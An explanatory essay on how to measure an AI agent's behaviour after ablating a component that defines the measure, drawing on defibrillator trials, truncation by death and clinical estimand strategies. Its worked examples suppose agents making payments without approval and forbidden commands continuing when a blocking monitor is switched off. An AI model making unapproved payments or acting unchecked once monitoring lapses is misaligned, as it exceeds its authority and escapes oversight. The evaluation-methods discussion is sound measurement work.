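# Measuring a behaviour after removing the mechanism that defines it

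## Why removing a mechanism can leave its measure without meaning

An ablation is the removal or disabling of one part of a system to see what changes. Physiologists long ago learned what many organs do by cutting them out of animals. People who build AI systems delete a module, withhold a tool or switch off a unit inside a neural network, and then run the system again. The part they take away is the component, and each condition being compared, such as the full system or the system without the component, is an arm. A baseline is whatever the investigator compares a measured value with. The method works when the measured quantity has a value in both arms, but sometimes it has no value in one arm because the component helped to define it.

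### The DEFINITE trial

A well-documented case in medicine involves the implantable defibrillator, a device that senses the heart's rhythm and delivers a shock when the lower chambers beat dangerously fast. *Prophylactic Defibrillator Implantation in Patients with Nonischemic Dilated Cardiomyopathy* (Kadish, Dyer and colleagues, 2004) describes the DEFINITE trial of 458 patients whose hearts had weakened for reasons other than coronary disease. The investigators assigned all of them standard drugs and randomly chose 229 to receive a defibrillator as well. Over an average of 29 months, 14 patients in the group without the device died suddenly of an arrhythmia (a disturbed heart rhythm), compared with 3 in the group with it.

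Two years later, *Are Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator Shocks a Surrogate for Sudden Cardiac Death* (Ellenbogen, Levine and colleagues, 2006) re-examined the same patients and counted 15 sudden deaths and cardiac arrests without the device and 3 with it. Of the 229 patients with the device, 33 had received a total of 70 "appropriate" shocks, given for a real ventricular arrhythmia rather than a false alarm. Shocks and sudden deaths together were more frequent in the device arm than sudden deaths were in the other arm, with a hazard ratio (the rate of events in one group divided by the rate in the other) of 2.12 and a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 3.89. The two rates should have been roughly equal if each appropriate shock had averted a death, as earlier trials had assumed. Taken literally, this would mean that the device doubled the patients' arrhythmic events while preventing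 most sudden deaths.

Random assignment rules out the explanation that sicker patients got the devices. The problem is that shocks can be counted only in patients who have a device, and the device follows a rule for when to treat. In DEFINITE, it treated a rate of 180 beats a minute as ventricular fibrillation. Once a shock has ended an arrhythmia, nobody can find out how the arrhythmia would have continued without it.

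Many of the arrhythmias that defibrillators treat would have stopped by themselves. De Sensi, Baratta and Limbruno (2026), in *Wearing Protection or Wearing Assumptions?*, review trials in which doctors set defibrillators to wait longer or react less readily. In one of them, PREPARE, 9% of patients had a shock in the first year, against 17% under the usual settings, with no rise in fainting from arrhythmia. In the EFFORTLESS study, which *Subcutaneous implantable cardioverter-defibrillators* reports, 233 arrhythmias, about a third of all the episodes the devices sensed, ended without treatment. De Sensi and colleagues also describe a wearable defibrillator with a button that lets a conscious patient hold back a shock. Twelve patients used the button during 24 episodes that turned out to be sustained ventricular tachycardia, a rhythm for which a shock counts as appropriate.

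In DEFINITE, the device arm had 12 fewer sudden deaths and arrests than the other arm, and 33 of its patients received appropriate shocks, so the device saved perhaps one in three of those patients. This estimate is imprecise because the counts are small and 23 patients in the group without a device received one later, but it is still far below one death prevented per shocked patient.

When Ellenbogen and colleagues also counted fainting as an event in both arms, the hazard ratio fell to 1.20, with a confidence interval that included 1. Patients can faint without a device, so this change made it possible to count nonfatal arrhythmias in the arm without devices. It only partly fixes the problem, since people also faint for other reasons.

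Researchers are still tempted to count shocks instead of sudden deaths because shocks are more common. Peek, Hindricks and colleagues (2024), in *Sudden cardiac death after myocardial infarction*, pooled 20 data sets and found that 18.4% of device carriers had appropriate therapy within three years, while 3.4% of patients with similarly weak hearts and no device died suddenly. They analysed the two groups separately because the endpoints differed, and also cited patient selection and device settings as reasons for the gap. Other papers still assume that appropriate therapy identifies patients who would probably have died without the device, as *Improving Risk Stratification in Sudden Cardiac Death Using Interpretable Machine Learning* (2025) does.

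### Potential outcomes

For a patient $i$, let $Y_i(1)$ be the outcome with the component and $Y_i(0)$ the outcome without it. Both potential outcomes belong to the same patient over the same period, but only one of them happens. The effect of the component on that patient is $Y_i(1) - Y_i(0)$. *Analysis of randomised trials with long-term follow-up* (Herbert, Kasza and Bø, 2018) explains that nobody can observe this difference for an individual, but random assignment allows an estimate of its average because each arm represents the same population. Counting a shock as a death averted assumes that $Y_i(0)$, the outcome without the device, was death, even though only $Y_i(1)$ occurred.

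The notation also requires "1" and "0" to each name a condition definite enough to have an outcome. Rubin (2006), in *Causal Inference Through Potential Outcomes and Principal Stratification*, relies here on the stable-unit-treatment-value assumption, which requires that a condition have no hidden versions with different results and that one unit's outcome not depend on which condition another unit received. In DEFINITE, "without the device" meant standard drugs, plus a defibrillator for anyone who went on to have a cardiac arrest or an unexplained faint that suggested an arrhythmia. "With the device" meant one model at one setting. Raising the threshold from 180 to 200 beats per minute would change the number of shocks under $Y(1)$, even in the same patients.

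AI experiments often don't specify what removing a mechanism means. Suppose an agent has a planner, a module that writes out the steps of a task before the agent acts. "Without the planner" might mean that the acting model receives an empty plan, or that its prompt never mentions plans. A model that is told to expect a plan but receives an empty one may well behave differently from a model that expects none, so these are two versions of $Y(0)$, the outcome without the planner. The experimenter has to choose one and state which. Even then, the chosen measure may be undefined in that condition.

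### Undefined, missing and zero

A blank cell in a table of results can stand for a zero, a missing value or an undefined one. Consider a DEFINITE patient who never had a defibrillator. The number of shocks that patient received from a defibrillator is a true zero, though the design guaranteed it before the trial began. The number of times the patient's heart raced past 180 beats a minute exists, and a portable monitor could have recorded it, but without a monitor it is missing. The share of the patient's shocks that were appropriate is undefined, because there were no shocks to take a share of, and no further measurement would supply a value.

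So whether the blank counts as missing data depends on the estimand, the exact quantity a study sets out to estimate. In the glossary of its E9(R1) guideline, ICH, the international body that harmonises the rules for drug trials, defines missing data as data that would be meaningful for a given estimand "but were not collected", and separates them from data that do not exist. If a patient dies before a planned measurement, the guideline says the measurement should generally not be treated as missing. This distinction can be hard to apply in practice. In *Questions to ICH E9 WG* (2025), EIWG, a working group on estimands, asked the guideline's drafters what "existence of the measurements" means, because practitioners were classifying the same laboratory assessments in different ways.

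Filling the blank with a zero is the commonest way to get this wrong, and Rubin's invented example shows the cost. A trial measures quality of life two years after treatment, and some patients die before then. Rubin marks their quality of life with an asterisk, as undefined. Suppose the population consists of four equally large groups:

| Patients | Quality of life if treated | Quality of life if untreated | Difference | Difference with 0 for each asterisk |
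|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survive either way | 900 | 700 | 200 | 200 |
| Survive only if treated | 600 | * | * | 600 |
| Survive only if untreated | * | 800 | * | −800 |
| Die either way | * | * | * | 0 |

The last column averages to zero. Half the patients survive under each condition, so an analyst who fills in zeros for those who died will report that the treatment has no effect on survival or quality of life. But the treatment adds 200 points for the only patients who have a quality of life under both conditions. Rubin objects that filling in zeros assumes being dead is worth exactly as much as the bottom of the scale, which is a value judgment. Someone might defend that judgment, but it doesn't come from the data.

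Missing values need different treatment from undefined ones. When patients drop out of contact, Herbert and colleagues recommend statistical imputation, which predicts an unrecorded value from recorded ones. They treat death as a separate problem. Imputing an undefined value produces a prediction of something that could not have existed.

### Four places where a component can enter a metric

A metric can depend on the removed component because the component produces the events that the metric counts. For example, if a metric counts the false entries that an agent's memory module writes per task, removing the module makes the count zero on every task. That count is correct, but it would be zero whether the module was excellent or bad.

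The component may instead supply the opportunities for the event to occur. DeepEval's *AI Agent Evaluation Metrics*, the guide to a software library for testing agents, defines tool correctness as the number of correctly used tools divided by the number of tools called. An agent without tools calls none, so the ratio is 0/0, which is undefined. The problem is harder to notice when only some tools are removed. If an agent loses one of its five tools, the ratio still has a value, but it covers a different set of calls. If the missing tool was the difficult one, the score will rise without any gain in skill.

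Removing a mechanism sometimes also removes the standard used to judge behaviour. If an agent's planner is removed, the log still contains all the agent's actions, but there is no plan to compare them with. To keep measuring departures, an experimenter needs another standard, such as a reference policy, which is a fixed rule that gives an action for any situation.

Finally, the removed component may be the detector used to determine whether the behaviour occurred. For example, a monitoring model might read an agent's commands, then block and count those that break a rule. If the monitor is switched off, the count stops, but the forbidden commands may continue or become more frequent. The outcome is missing but still defined, because anyone with the command log and a second detector could count those commands.

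One component can have several of these roles. The defibrillator delivers the shock, which is the event, and acts as the detector by sensing the rhythm. It also stored the recordings that reviewers used as evidence when judging whether a shock was appropriate.

### The strike-out test

To find such a dependence before running anything, write the metric as a formula, strike out every term that the component produces, and see what is left. Take "the share of steps that depart from the planner's plan". For each step $t$, let $c_t$ be 1 if the plan prescribes an action for that step and 0 if it does not, and let $d_t$ be 1 if the agent's action differs from the prescribed one and 0 if it matches. The metric is

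$$D = \frac{\sum_t c_t \, d_t}{\sum_t c_t}$$

Without a planner, no step has a prescribed action, so $d_t$ is undefined and $c_t$ is 0 at every step. We still have the list of actions, but the denominator is 0 and the measure becomes 0/0.

Software seldom shows that the measure is 0/0. If the programmer has guarded against division by zero, the output is often 0, which looks like perfect obedience to the plan. If the code compares every action with an empty entry where the plan should be, and divides by the number of steps, each action counts as a departure and the output is 1, which looks like total disobedience. The value reported for this undefined quantity thus depends on a line of code written without ablation in mind.

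Some working evaluators are designed to give an agent full marks when it states no plan, even though adherence is then undefined. According to DeepEval's *Plan Adherence*, the metric looks for a plan in the agent's recorded reasoning, and if it finds none it "passes by default with a score of 1". In one mode, the judging model can answer that the agent states no plan, which the software treats as not applicable and then converts to a 1. Nous, another set of evaluators, instructs its judging model to give 1.0 as the "benefit of the doubt" when the agent stated no plan, although its source code correctly returns no score when the agent's messages are missing from the record.

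DeepEval's default of scoring 1 when an agent states no plan is defensible for a pass-or-fail check on a finished product, since the agent has not departed from any plan. DeepEval also warns that an unexpected perfect score usually means the agent's reasoning was not logged. In an ablation, however, the default can make the comparison misleading. Suppose the full system averages 0.80 for adherence on 100 tasks. Without the planner, the agent states no plan on 70 tasks and scores 1 on each. On the other 30, it improvises a plan in its reasoning and scores 0.60. The ablated system therefore averages 0.88, and the planner seems to make the agent less likely to follow plans. But 70 of those scores don't measure adherence at all, because there was no plan to follow, and the rest measure adherence to plans that the planner did not write.

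The test also picks out the metrics that survive. Applied to five of the metrics that DeepEval describes, for two different removals, it gives:

| Metric | What it compares | Planner removed | All tools removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan adherence | Task and plan with the steps taken | Undefined | Defined, if the agent still plans |
| Plan quality | Task with plan | Undefined | Defined, if the agent still plans |
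| Tool correctness | Correctly used tools with all tools called | Defined, if the agent calls tools | Undefined |
| Step efficiency | Task with the steps taken | Defined | Defined |
| Task completion | Task with the outcome | Defined | Defined |

A planner produces the instructions in its plan, but it only influences how many steps the agent takes and whether it finishes. Terms that the planner only influences must stay in the measure, because the ablation is meant to reveal that influence. A workable test is whether the term would have a value in a system that had never contained the component. An agent that never had a planner still takes some number of steps, but it has no plan and therefore no third instruction. Step efficiency still needs some care, since the log may list the planner's own calls among the steps, which would make the ablated arm look more efficient only because those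 calls are gone.

DEFINITE's main endpoint, death from any cause, keeps its meaning in patients without a defibrillator because no part of the count comes from the device. Classifying a death as sudden requires someone to judge the cause, so Kadish and colleagues used a committee that did not know which patients had devices, and first removed anything from the medical notes that could reveal one. Counting deaths from any cause was sounder but gave a less precise result. There were 28 deaths with the device and 40 without it, a hazard ratio of 0.65 with an interval from 0.40 to 1.06, so the trial could not rule out that the device made no difference to survival.

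If removing the mechanism also removes something the measure needs, the experimenter may be able to restore it, for instance with a shadow run, in which the planner keeps writing plans that the agent never sees. Until then, the accurate entry for the ablated arm is "not applicable", stored as its own value and left out of the average, with the number of such tasks reported beside the score.

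## Deciding which question the comparison should answer

When an outcome is undefined for some runs, an experimenter can leave those runs out, give them a value, or measure something else. Each choice answers a different question, and the same runs can make a planner look harmful, useless or valuable depending on the choice. Statisticians know this problem best from trials in which patients die before anyone can measure the outcome.

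### Truncation by death

Truncation by death means that a patient's death makes a planned measurement undefined. In *Estimating treatment effects in trials with outcome data truncated by death*, Pham, Kahan and colleagues (2025) work through SCORAD, a trial that compared a single dose of radiotherapy with a five-day course in 686 patients whose cancer was pressing on the spinal canal. They wanted to compare quality of life at eight weeks, on a scale from 0 to 100. By the end of the window for the eight-week visit, 138 of the 345 single-dose patients and 129 of the 341 five-day patients had died without giving a score. Another 81 single-dose patients and 90 five-day patients were alive but had no score on record, so their scores were missing rather than undefined.

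Many trial teams exclude patients who died and compare the survivors. Random assignment makes the two arms alike at the start, but the treatment then affects who survives. Rubin shows how this can mislead with a version of his invented trial in which the four groups have unequal sizes: 20% of patients survive either way, 40% survive only if treated, 20% survive only if untreated, and 20% die either way. Among treated survivors, a third have an average quality of life of 900 and two thirds an average of 600, for an overall average of 700. Untreated survivors are an even mixture of groups averaging 700 and 800, so their overall average is 750. Treated survivors therefore average 50 points less, even though the treatment still adds 200 points for those who survive either way. The gap arises because the treatment keeps some people alive in poor health and kills others who would have been in good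 health.

Comparing patients of the same age does not fix this. *Truncation by death in the sufficient-cause framework* (Gonçalves, Yamamoto and Suzuki, 2026) describes people who survive only if they are under 60 and receive the treatment. Among survivors under 60, these people appear only in the treated group.

An outcome can be undefined for reasons other than death. Seuc, Peregoudov and colleagues (2013), in *Intermediate outcomes in randomized clinical trials*, discuss a plan to give 1,410 women calcium or a placebo before pregnancy, to see whether calcium prevents preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. They expected about half the women to conceive. The outcome is undefined for the rest, who could neither develop preeclampsia nor avoid it. But if calcium doesn't affect who conceives, the pregnant women in the two arms are comparable, and the analyst can compare them directly.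 So the first thing to check in an ablation is whether removing the component changes which runs have a defined outcome.

Suppose an agent works on 100 tasks, each ending in a payment that it must not make without approval. The experimenter runs every task once with a planner and once without, and counts the payments made without approval.

| Tasks | Number | Violations with planner | Violations without planner |
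|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the final step either way | 50 | 10 | 15 |
| Reach it only with the planner | 30 | 15 | undefined |
| Never reach it | 20 | undefined | undefined |

If the experimenter compares only the runs that arrive, the agent breaks the rule in 25 of 80 runs with the planner (31.25%) and 15 of 50 without it (30%). The planner seems to make almost no difference, but the two rates cover different sets of tasks. Of the 80 runs with the planner, 30 are on tasks that the ablated agent never got through, and the full system broke the rule in half of those 30.

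### The five strategies of ICH E9(R1)

ICH calls an event intercurrent if it happens after treatment begins and affects what a measurement means or whether the measurement exists. Its guideline, which FDA issued in the United States as *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021), offers five strategies for handling these events. Researchers choose a strategy for each kind of event before they choose a method of analysis, so one study may use several.

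Under the treatment policy strategy, the researcher uses the outcome whether or not the event occurred. The comparison then shows what happens when people are assigned to a treatment, whatever events follow. DEFINITE took this approach by allowing some patients in the arm without the device to receive defibrillators later. In an ablation, the event might be an agent without a planner improvising a plan in its reasoning. The experimenter scores the run anyway and learns what would happen to a working product if its planner were removed.

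Kahan, Hindley and colleagues (2024), in *The estimands framework*, add the condition that the event must occur in ordinary practice. If an engineer rescues stuck runs only in the laboratory, the result doesn't describe the product. Fletcher, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials*, find a contradiction in ICH's wording, which describes the event both as irrelevant and as part of the treatment. For the agent, "part of the treatment" is the better reading, since removing the planner leads the agent to improvise. The experimenter should therefore report the result together with the number of runs in which the agent improvised.

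This strategy works for task completion, which has a value in every run. It can't be used for violations at the payment step, because a run that stopped earlier has no behaviour at that step to score. The FDA excludes it for death and other terminal events for the same reason.

The hypothetical strategy estimates what the outcome would have been if the event had not happened. For SCORAD, that means quality of life at eight weeks if nobody had died. Kahan and colleagues require the researcher to say how the event would have been avoided, and nobody can do that for death in a cancer trial. Analysts may still use this strategy by accident when they fit a linear mixed model, which estimates a patient's course from repeated scores. Pham and colleagues point out that such a model treats values after death like any other unrecorded values. It therefore estimates the effect as if the patients who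 died had lived.

With an agent, the experimenter can create the hypothetical situation. For every task, someone prepares a state in which all the earlier steps are complete, and each version of the agent takes only the final step, so all 100 tasks have an outcome in both arms. The result depends on who prepared the state. If the state came from a run with the planner and still contains the planner's notes, the ablated agent has part of the planner back. Without such an experiment, the table gives only wide ranges for the two rates. Twenty tasks have no outcome with the planner, so the rate with it could be anything from 25% to 45%. Fifty have no outcome without the planner, so the rate without it could be anything from 15% to 65%.

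A researcher can also imagine the event happening less often instead of never. Deng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) offer both versions in *tteICE*, a software package for such analyses: one with no intercurrent events, and one where they occur in the treated arm at the rate seen in the control arm. For the agent, the second version would mean cutting off the full system's runs at each step as often as the ablated agent's runs stop by themselves. A researcher who asks what would happen "if runs hadn't stopped early" therefore still has to specify whether runs would never stop early or would stop at some other rate.

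The composite strategy makes the event part of the outcome. In SCORAD, the analyst might give everyone who died a score of 0, or a negative score if they think death is worse than the lowest quality of life on the scale. Pham and colleagues stress that each choice defines a different estimand. For the agent, a natural composite is a clean completion, in which the run reaches the final step and breaks no rule there. The full system achieves this on 55 of 100 tasks and the ablated system on 35.

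Another composite counts a run that never arrives as having no violation. That gives 25 violations per 100 tasks started with the planner and 15 without it. Hernán, Stensrud and colleagues (2026), in *Estimand frameworks for causal inference in clinical research and regulatory decision making*, call this kind of comparison a total effect. It is a legitimate quantity, but a system can score better on it by failing. Kahan and colleagues give the example of a covid trial that counts days on a ventilator. Patients who die early spend fewer days on one, so death can look like a good result. Likewise, an agent that crashes on its first step counts as having no violation because it never makes an unapproved payment.

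The while-on-treatment strategy uses only what happened before the event. In SCORAD, this could be each patient's last score before death, or the average of all scores up to then. For an agent, it could be the number of violations per step until the run ends. This can mislead when the arms cover different stretches of the work. Suppose both versions of an agent break a rule on 1% of their first ten steps and on 5% of their next ten. The version that completes all twenty steps has an average rate of 3%, while the one that always stops after ten has a rate of 1%. Removing the planner would seem to make the agent three times safer, although both versions behave identically at every step they share.

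Hernán and colleagues go further and object that this strategy is only a way of handling the data and doesn't define an effect. Kahan and colleagues count it among the strategies that a randomised trial can estimate with few assumptions. These positions are compatible, because the rate is easy to estimate and correctly describes the runs as they occurred, but doesn't separate the planner's effect on conduct from its effect on how long runs last. A report of such a rate should at least show how far the runs got in each arm.

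The principal stratum strategy changes the population. A principal stratum is a group of units defined by what would happen to them under both conditions. In SCORAD, the relevant group is the patients who would have lived to eight weeks under either form of radiotherapy. Let $S_i(1)$ be 1 if unit $i$ would have a defined outcome with the treatment, or with the component, and 0 if not, and let $S_i(0)$ be the same without it. The effect in this stratum is

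$$E\left[\,Y_i(1) - Y_i(0) \mid S_i(1) = 1,\; S_i(0) = 1\,\right]$$

which statisticians call the survivor average causal effect. In the agent example the stratum consists of the 50 tasks that reach the final step either way. The violation rate there is 20% with the planner and 30% without it.

The FDA warns against confusing this group with the units that happened to avoid the event in their own arm. The two coincide only if the treatment has no effect on the event. Kahan and colleagues describe such a case in FLO-ELA, a trial of two ways to give fluids during emergency bowel surgery. Some operations were likely to be cancelled after randomisation for reasons unrelated to the fluids, so the analyst could leave those patients out of both arms. Similarly, in an agent experiment, if a task crashes before the planner would have written its first line, the planner can't have caused the crash,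 and the experimenter can drop the task from both arms.

### Why the verdict on the planner changes

| Measure | With planner | Without planner | The planner looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations, only runs that arrive | 31.25% | 30% | slightly worse |
| Violations, tasks that arrive either way (principal stratum) | 20% | 30% | better |
| Violations per task started (composite) | 25% | 15% | worse |
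| Clean completions per task started (composite) | 55% | 35% | better |
| Violations if every run arrived (hypothetical) | 25–45% | 15–65% | undecided |

All five rows describe the same runs, but they disagree because the planner has two effects. It prevents 5 violations on the 50 tasks that reach the payment step with or without it, and it brings 30 more tasks to that step, which produce 15 violations and 15 clean completions. Counting violations per task started combines the 5 prevented violations and the 15 added ones into a net increase of 10. Counting clean completions shows a gain of 20, with 5 from the original 50 tasks and 15 from the additional 30. Comparing only the runs that reach the payment step includes the additional tasks in the average with the planner but not in the average without it, so the result matches neither effect.

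Which row matters depends on the decision. A bank that has to repay every unapproved payment should look at violations per task started, since it pays for all 25. Someone who wants to know whether plans make the agent more careful needs the principal stratum. A customer who only wants the work finished properly would look at clean completions.

Two of these people can agree on every fact and still disagree about the planner. Suppose a clean completion scores 1, a run that never arrives scores 0, and a violation scores $-k$. Then 100 tasks score $55 - 25k$ with the planner and $35 - 15k$ without it. The totals are equal at $k = 2$, so the planner is worth having only if a violation is less than twice as bad as a clean completion is good. The experimenter can't measure $k$ from the runs. If they don't know who will use the result, they can report arrivals, violations and clean completions separately,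 and let readers choose their own $k$.

### The dispute over principal strata

Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin introduced principal stratification under that name in 2002. It is attractive because the assigned treatment can't change a patient's stratum, just as it can't change the patient's age at the start of the trial. Treatment can affect whether a patient survives, but not whether that patient would survive under both treatments. Dividing patients by stratum therefore preserves the benefits of random assignment. Rubin holds that a causal effect has to compare potential outcomes for a common set of units, and the comparison of survivors does not do this.

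Vaccine research supplied some of the strongest practical cases. The amount of virus in the blood after an HIV infection exists only for people who become infected, and a vaccine may change which people do. At a panel recorded in *University of Pennsylvania 11th annual conference on statistical issues in clinical trials*, Devan Mehrotra defended a trial whose main analysis used a principal stratum, the people who would become infected with or without the vaccine. The trial used this stratum because the vaccine under development was less likely to prevent infection.

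The stratum is hard to identify. Suppose the experimenter had a large pool of tasks like the 100 above and randomly assigned each to one arm, running it only once. The experimenter would see that 80% of runs arrive with the planner and 50% without it, with violation rates of 31.25% and 30%, but couldn't tell which of the full system's runs would also have arrived without the planner.

A common approach is to assume monotonicity, which here means that the planner never stops a task from arriving. *Uncovering treatment effect heterogeneity in pragmatic gerontology trials* (2026) makes the corresponding assumption that telecare never causes a death, which is plausible. Every survivor in the control arm would then also have survived with telecare. By the same reasoning, every ablated run that arrives belongs to the stratum, and the stratum's violation rate without the planner is 30%.

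The stratum's violation rate with the planner remains unknown. Out of every 100 tasks in that arm, 80 arrive and 25 of these produce violations, but only 50 of the 80 belong to the stratum. Anywhere from none to all of the 25 violations could be among those 50, so the stratum's rate is between 0% and 50%, and the planner's effect is between 30 percentage points fewer violations and 20 points more. Without monotonicity, the stratum might contain as few as 30 tasks in 100, and the range for the effect widens to between 50 points fewer and 83 points more.

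Further assumptions give a narrower answer, though not necessarily a correct one. *Implementing the principal stratum strategy for intercurrent events with survival outcomes* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains a method that relies on principal ignorability, the assumption that units which look alike at the start would have similar outcomes in a given arm, whichever stratum they belong to. If the experimenter knows nothing about the tasks beforehand, this assumption sets the stratum's rate with the planner at 31.25%, the same as for all the runs that arrive, but the true rate is 20%.

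Rubin's invented trial shows how a false assumption can mislead. Without assumptions, the data place the effect on quality of life between −200 and 200. Assuming monotonicity narrows the range to between −150 and 0, which excludes the true value of 200. The assumption is false because some patients survive only if untreated, but the survival figures of 60% and 40% look compatible with it.

Information from before the trial is safer. Rubin adds a measure of each patient's initial quality of life that differs sharply among the four groups, and the analyst can then recover all the true values. For agents, a comparable measure might be how often an older system finished each task, or how many steps a person needs. The measure has to be taken before the ablation, because anything measured during the run may depend on the planner.

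Critics doubt that the stratum is worth finding. Pearl (2011), in *Principal Stratification*, asked whether principal stratification was a goal of research or merely a tool, and challenged its users to explain what its effects were good for. Gilbert, Hudgens and Wolfson (2011), in *Commentary on "Principal stratification"*, used the example of HIV vaccines to argue that some effects on people who become infected are of scientific interest. Dawid and Didelez (2012), in *Imagine a Can Opener*, extended Pearl's criticism, arguing that the analysis is meaningful only in rare cases of "strong functional dependence" and may be inappropriate even then. Functional dependence means that a unit's own state and its treatment together fully determine what happens to it.

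One later objection concerns the assumptions that identify the effect in a stratum. They link what happens to a unit under one condition with what would have happened to it under the other, and according to *Causal inference with recurrent and competing events* (2023), no real-world experiment can refute them. At the Pennsylvania panel, Eric Tchetgen Tchetgen complained that nobody knows who belongs to the stratum, either in the trial or in the next population. Hernán and colleagues conclude that effects in the stratum have no direct relevance for people deciding whether to use a treatment, since a doctor can't prescribe to a group that nobody can identify.

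Kahan and colleagues illustrate this worry with a hypothetical asthma drug that causes severe side effects in most patients and helps the few who can tolerate it. The effect among those few is positive, but a doctor who prescribes the drug on that basis will harm most of the people who take it. Similarly, the planner makes the agent more careful on 50 tasks, but a company that installs it will also get the 15 violations on the other 30.

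The criticism is strongest against using a principal stratum alone to decide whether to deploy something, and weaker when the question is about conduct. Someone who asks whether the planner makes the agent more careful at the payment step wants to compare comparable cases, and the measures per task started don't do that. The experimenter can then report the effect in the stratum with its bounds and the stratum's estimated size, next to a measure that covers every task.

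Separable effects are an alternative that keeps the question about conduct but relies on a different kind of assumption. Hernán and colleagues define a separable direct effect as the effect of a treatment through mechanisms that do not affect the competing event, which in their example is death from another cause. Suppose the planner writes a sequence of steps, which helps the agent reach the payment step, and reminders about approval, which matter only once it gets there. The experimenter can build a version that writes the steps but omits the reminders. If the same 80 tasks reach the payment step with either version, the violation rates there are directly comparable. If 36 of those tasks had violations without the reminders and 25 had them with the reminders, the reminders would have cut the rate from 45% to 31.25%.

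The experimenter can test part of this assumption by checking whether the reminders change the arrival rate. Anyone can also identify the tasks the effect applies to by running the version that writes only steps. But this is the effect of the reminders alone, and the whole planner may have a larger or smaller effect. If every sentence of the planner's advice affects both progress and conduct, the advice can't be split cleanly, so there is no separable effect to estimate.

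### Replaying a task from a saved state

Software can often be restarted from the same state, whereas a patient can't repeat the same eight weeks. An experimenter saves the agent's conversation, files, databases and clock, runs the task with the planner, then restores everything and runs the task without it. The experimenter then observes both $S_i(1)$ and $S_i(0)$ for each task, and so can fill in the table of 100 tasks and identify which 50 are in the stratum.

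For a fully deterministic system, this removes the objection that nobody can observe membership. The saved state and the presence or absence of the planner determine the whole run, which is the functional dependence that Dawid and Didelez require. The experimenter also doesn't need to assume monotonicity, because the data will include any task that arrives only without the planner. All this depends on restoring the state completely. If the agent uses a live website that changes between the two runs, or sends an email that someone answers, the second run doesn't start where the first one did.

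Most language-model agents are not deterministic. The model assigns probabilities to possible next words and picks among them at random, so the same agent may finish a task on one run and fail it on the next. Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of finishing each of 100 tasks with the planner and a 50% chance without it. If the experimenter runs each task once with the planner and once without, and the two outcomes are independent, the agent will finish about 40 tasks both times, 40 only with the planner, 10 only without it and 10 neither time. The tasks all have the same odds, and the planner improves the agent's chances on every one, but the results appear to show four kinds of task, including one that the planner hinders.

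Zhou and colleagues describe a weaker, stochastic form of monotonicity, which compares only the probabilities of the event in the two arms. It holds in this example, but it doesn't rule out tasks that happen to arrive only without the planner. So, unlike the stricter form, it can't be used to sort individual runs into strata.

Reusing the same random numbers in both arms is of limited help. The plan changes the text that the model reads, which changes the probabilities of the next words, so the same random number may select a different word from the start. The experimenter can still define a unit as a task plus a particular sequence of random numbers. Every unit then belongs to one stratum, and the experimenter can observe which. But a trivial change in the wording of the prompt may move the unit to another stratum, so membership is not a stable property of the task.

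It is more useful to run each task repeatedly. With 20 runs per task in each arm, the experimenter can estimate how often each task arrives and select the tasks that almost always arrive in both. Some tasks will be selected by luck, since a task that arrives 90% of the time has a 12% chance of arriving in all 20 runs, so it is better to select tasks using one batch of runs and measure violations on a fresh batch. Anyone with the same system can repeat the selection, which answers much of the complaint that nobody knows which tasks are in the stratum.

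Comparing only the runs that reach the payment step can still mislead when an agent reaches it in only some runs of a task. Without a planner, an agent might reach payment only when it stumbles on an easy route, and that route might also display a reminder to get approval. The runs that reach payment would then have fewer violations for reasons unrelated to how the agent behaves on the routes that the planner makes possible. More repetitions make both rates more precise but don't make the runs comparable. For these tasks, the experimenter can report bounds or start both versions from a prepared state at the payment step, which changes the question to the hypothetical one of how each version would behave if it got there.

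Replay also doesn't resolve Tchetgen Tchetgen's worry about the next population, because the tasks that one model finishes in both arms may not be the ones its successor finishes in both. The experimenter can rebuild the list of tasks for each new model, as long as the outcome still exists in some runs of both arms.

### When the behaviour is undefined in every ablated run

In the payment example, half of the ablated runs had an outcome. Departure from the planner's plan is a harder case, because without the planner no run has such a plan. $S_i(0)$ is therefore 0 for every task, and no task has both $S_i(1) = 1$ and $S_i(0) = 1$. The principal stratum is empty, so the average effect within it is undefined, like the measure itself. Replay, better information about the tasks and a larger sample cannot change this.

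The other strategies don't make the original measure usable either. The treatment policy strategy requires a value for departures in every run, and runs without a plan have none. The while on treatment strategy requires data from before the plan disappeared, but the ablated runs had no planner from the first step. Under the composite strategy, the analyst could assign a score to runs without a plan, but every ablated run would then get the same score, and the difference between the arms would depend on the score the analyst chose. Kahan and colleagues advise against composites for events that affect only one arm, because the outcome is then defined differently in each arm.

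The hypothetical strategy at least makes it clear that the analyst must specify a plan before estimating how often the ablated agent would have departed from it. The plan must come from outside the ablated system, so the experimenter can either take it from a shadow run of the planner or replace it with a reference policy that prescribes actions in both arms. Otherwise the analyst must redefine the outcome as something both systems can do, such as finishing the task or making a payment without approval.

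## Recording what the removed component would have done

In a shadow run, a component such as a planner works as usual, but its output goes into a log and affects nothing else. Suppose an agent takes the planned action on 80% of steps when it reads the plan and on 55% when it doesn't. An agent can't follow a plan it hasn't seen, so the 55% is how often the agent and the planner happen to choose the same action. The 25-point gap is a first estimate of how much reading the plan increases that agreement.

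Shadow runs are most useful for components that act only occasionally, such as a memory module that warns an agent when it is about to repeat an old mistake. If the experimenter switches the whole module off, there is no record of which prompts would have triggered a warning, and those few prompts are the only ones where the module could have helped.

### Blocking the effect and keeping the trigger

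Such a module has a trigger that determines whether it acts, a step that produces the message, and a step that delivers the message to the agent. The ablation should block only the delivery step.

1. Put a switch at the last point before the module's output reaches anything the agent can read or use.
2. Randomly assign each session to have the switch on or off.
3. In both arms, run the trigger and the decision on every prompt. Log the prompt, whether the trigger fired, and the exact message, before the code checks the switch.
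4. Deliver the message if the switch is on, and discard it if the switch is off.
5. Compare what happened after the logged triggers in the two arms.

The log needs a row for every prompt, including those where the trigger did not fire. Without those rows, nobody can calculate how often the trigger fires, or distinguish a week in which it never fired from one in which the logging had crashed.

Suppose each arm has 1,000 prompts, each opening a fresh session, and 50 of them trigger a warning about a past mistake.

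| Prompts | Number in each arm | Repeated mistakes, warnings blocked | Repeated mistakes, warnings shown | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger fires | 50 | 15 (30%) | 5 (10%) | 20 points |
| Trigger stays silent | 950 | 95 (10%) | 95 (10%) | 0 |
| All | 1,000 | 110 (11%) | 100 (10%) | 1 point |

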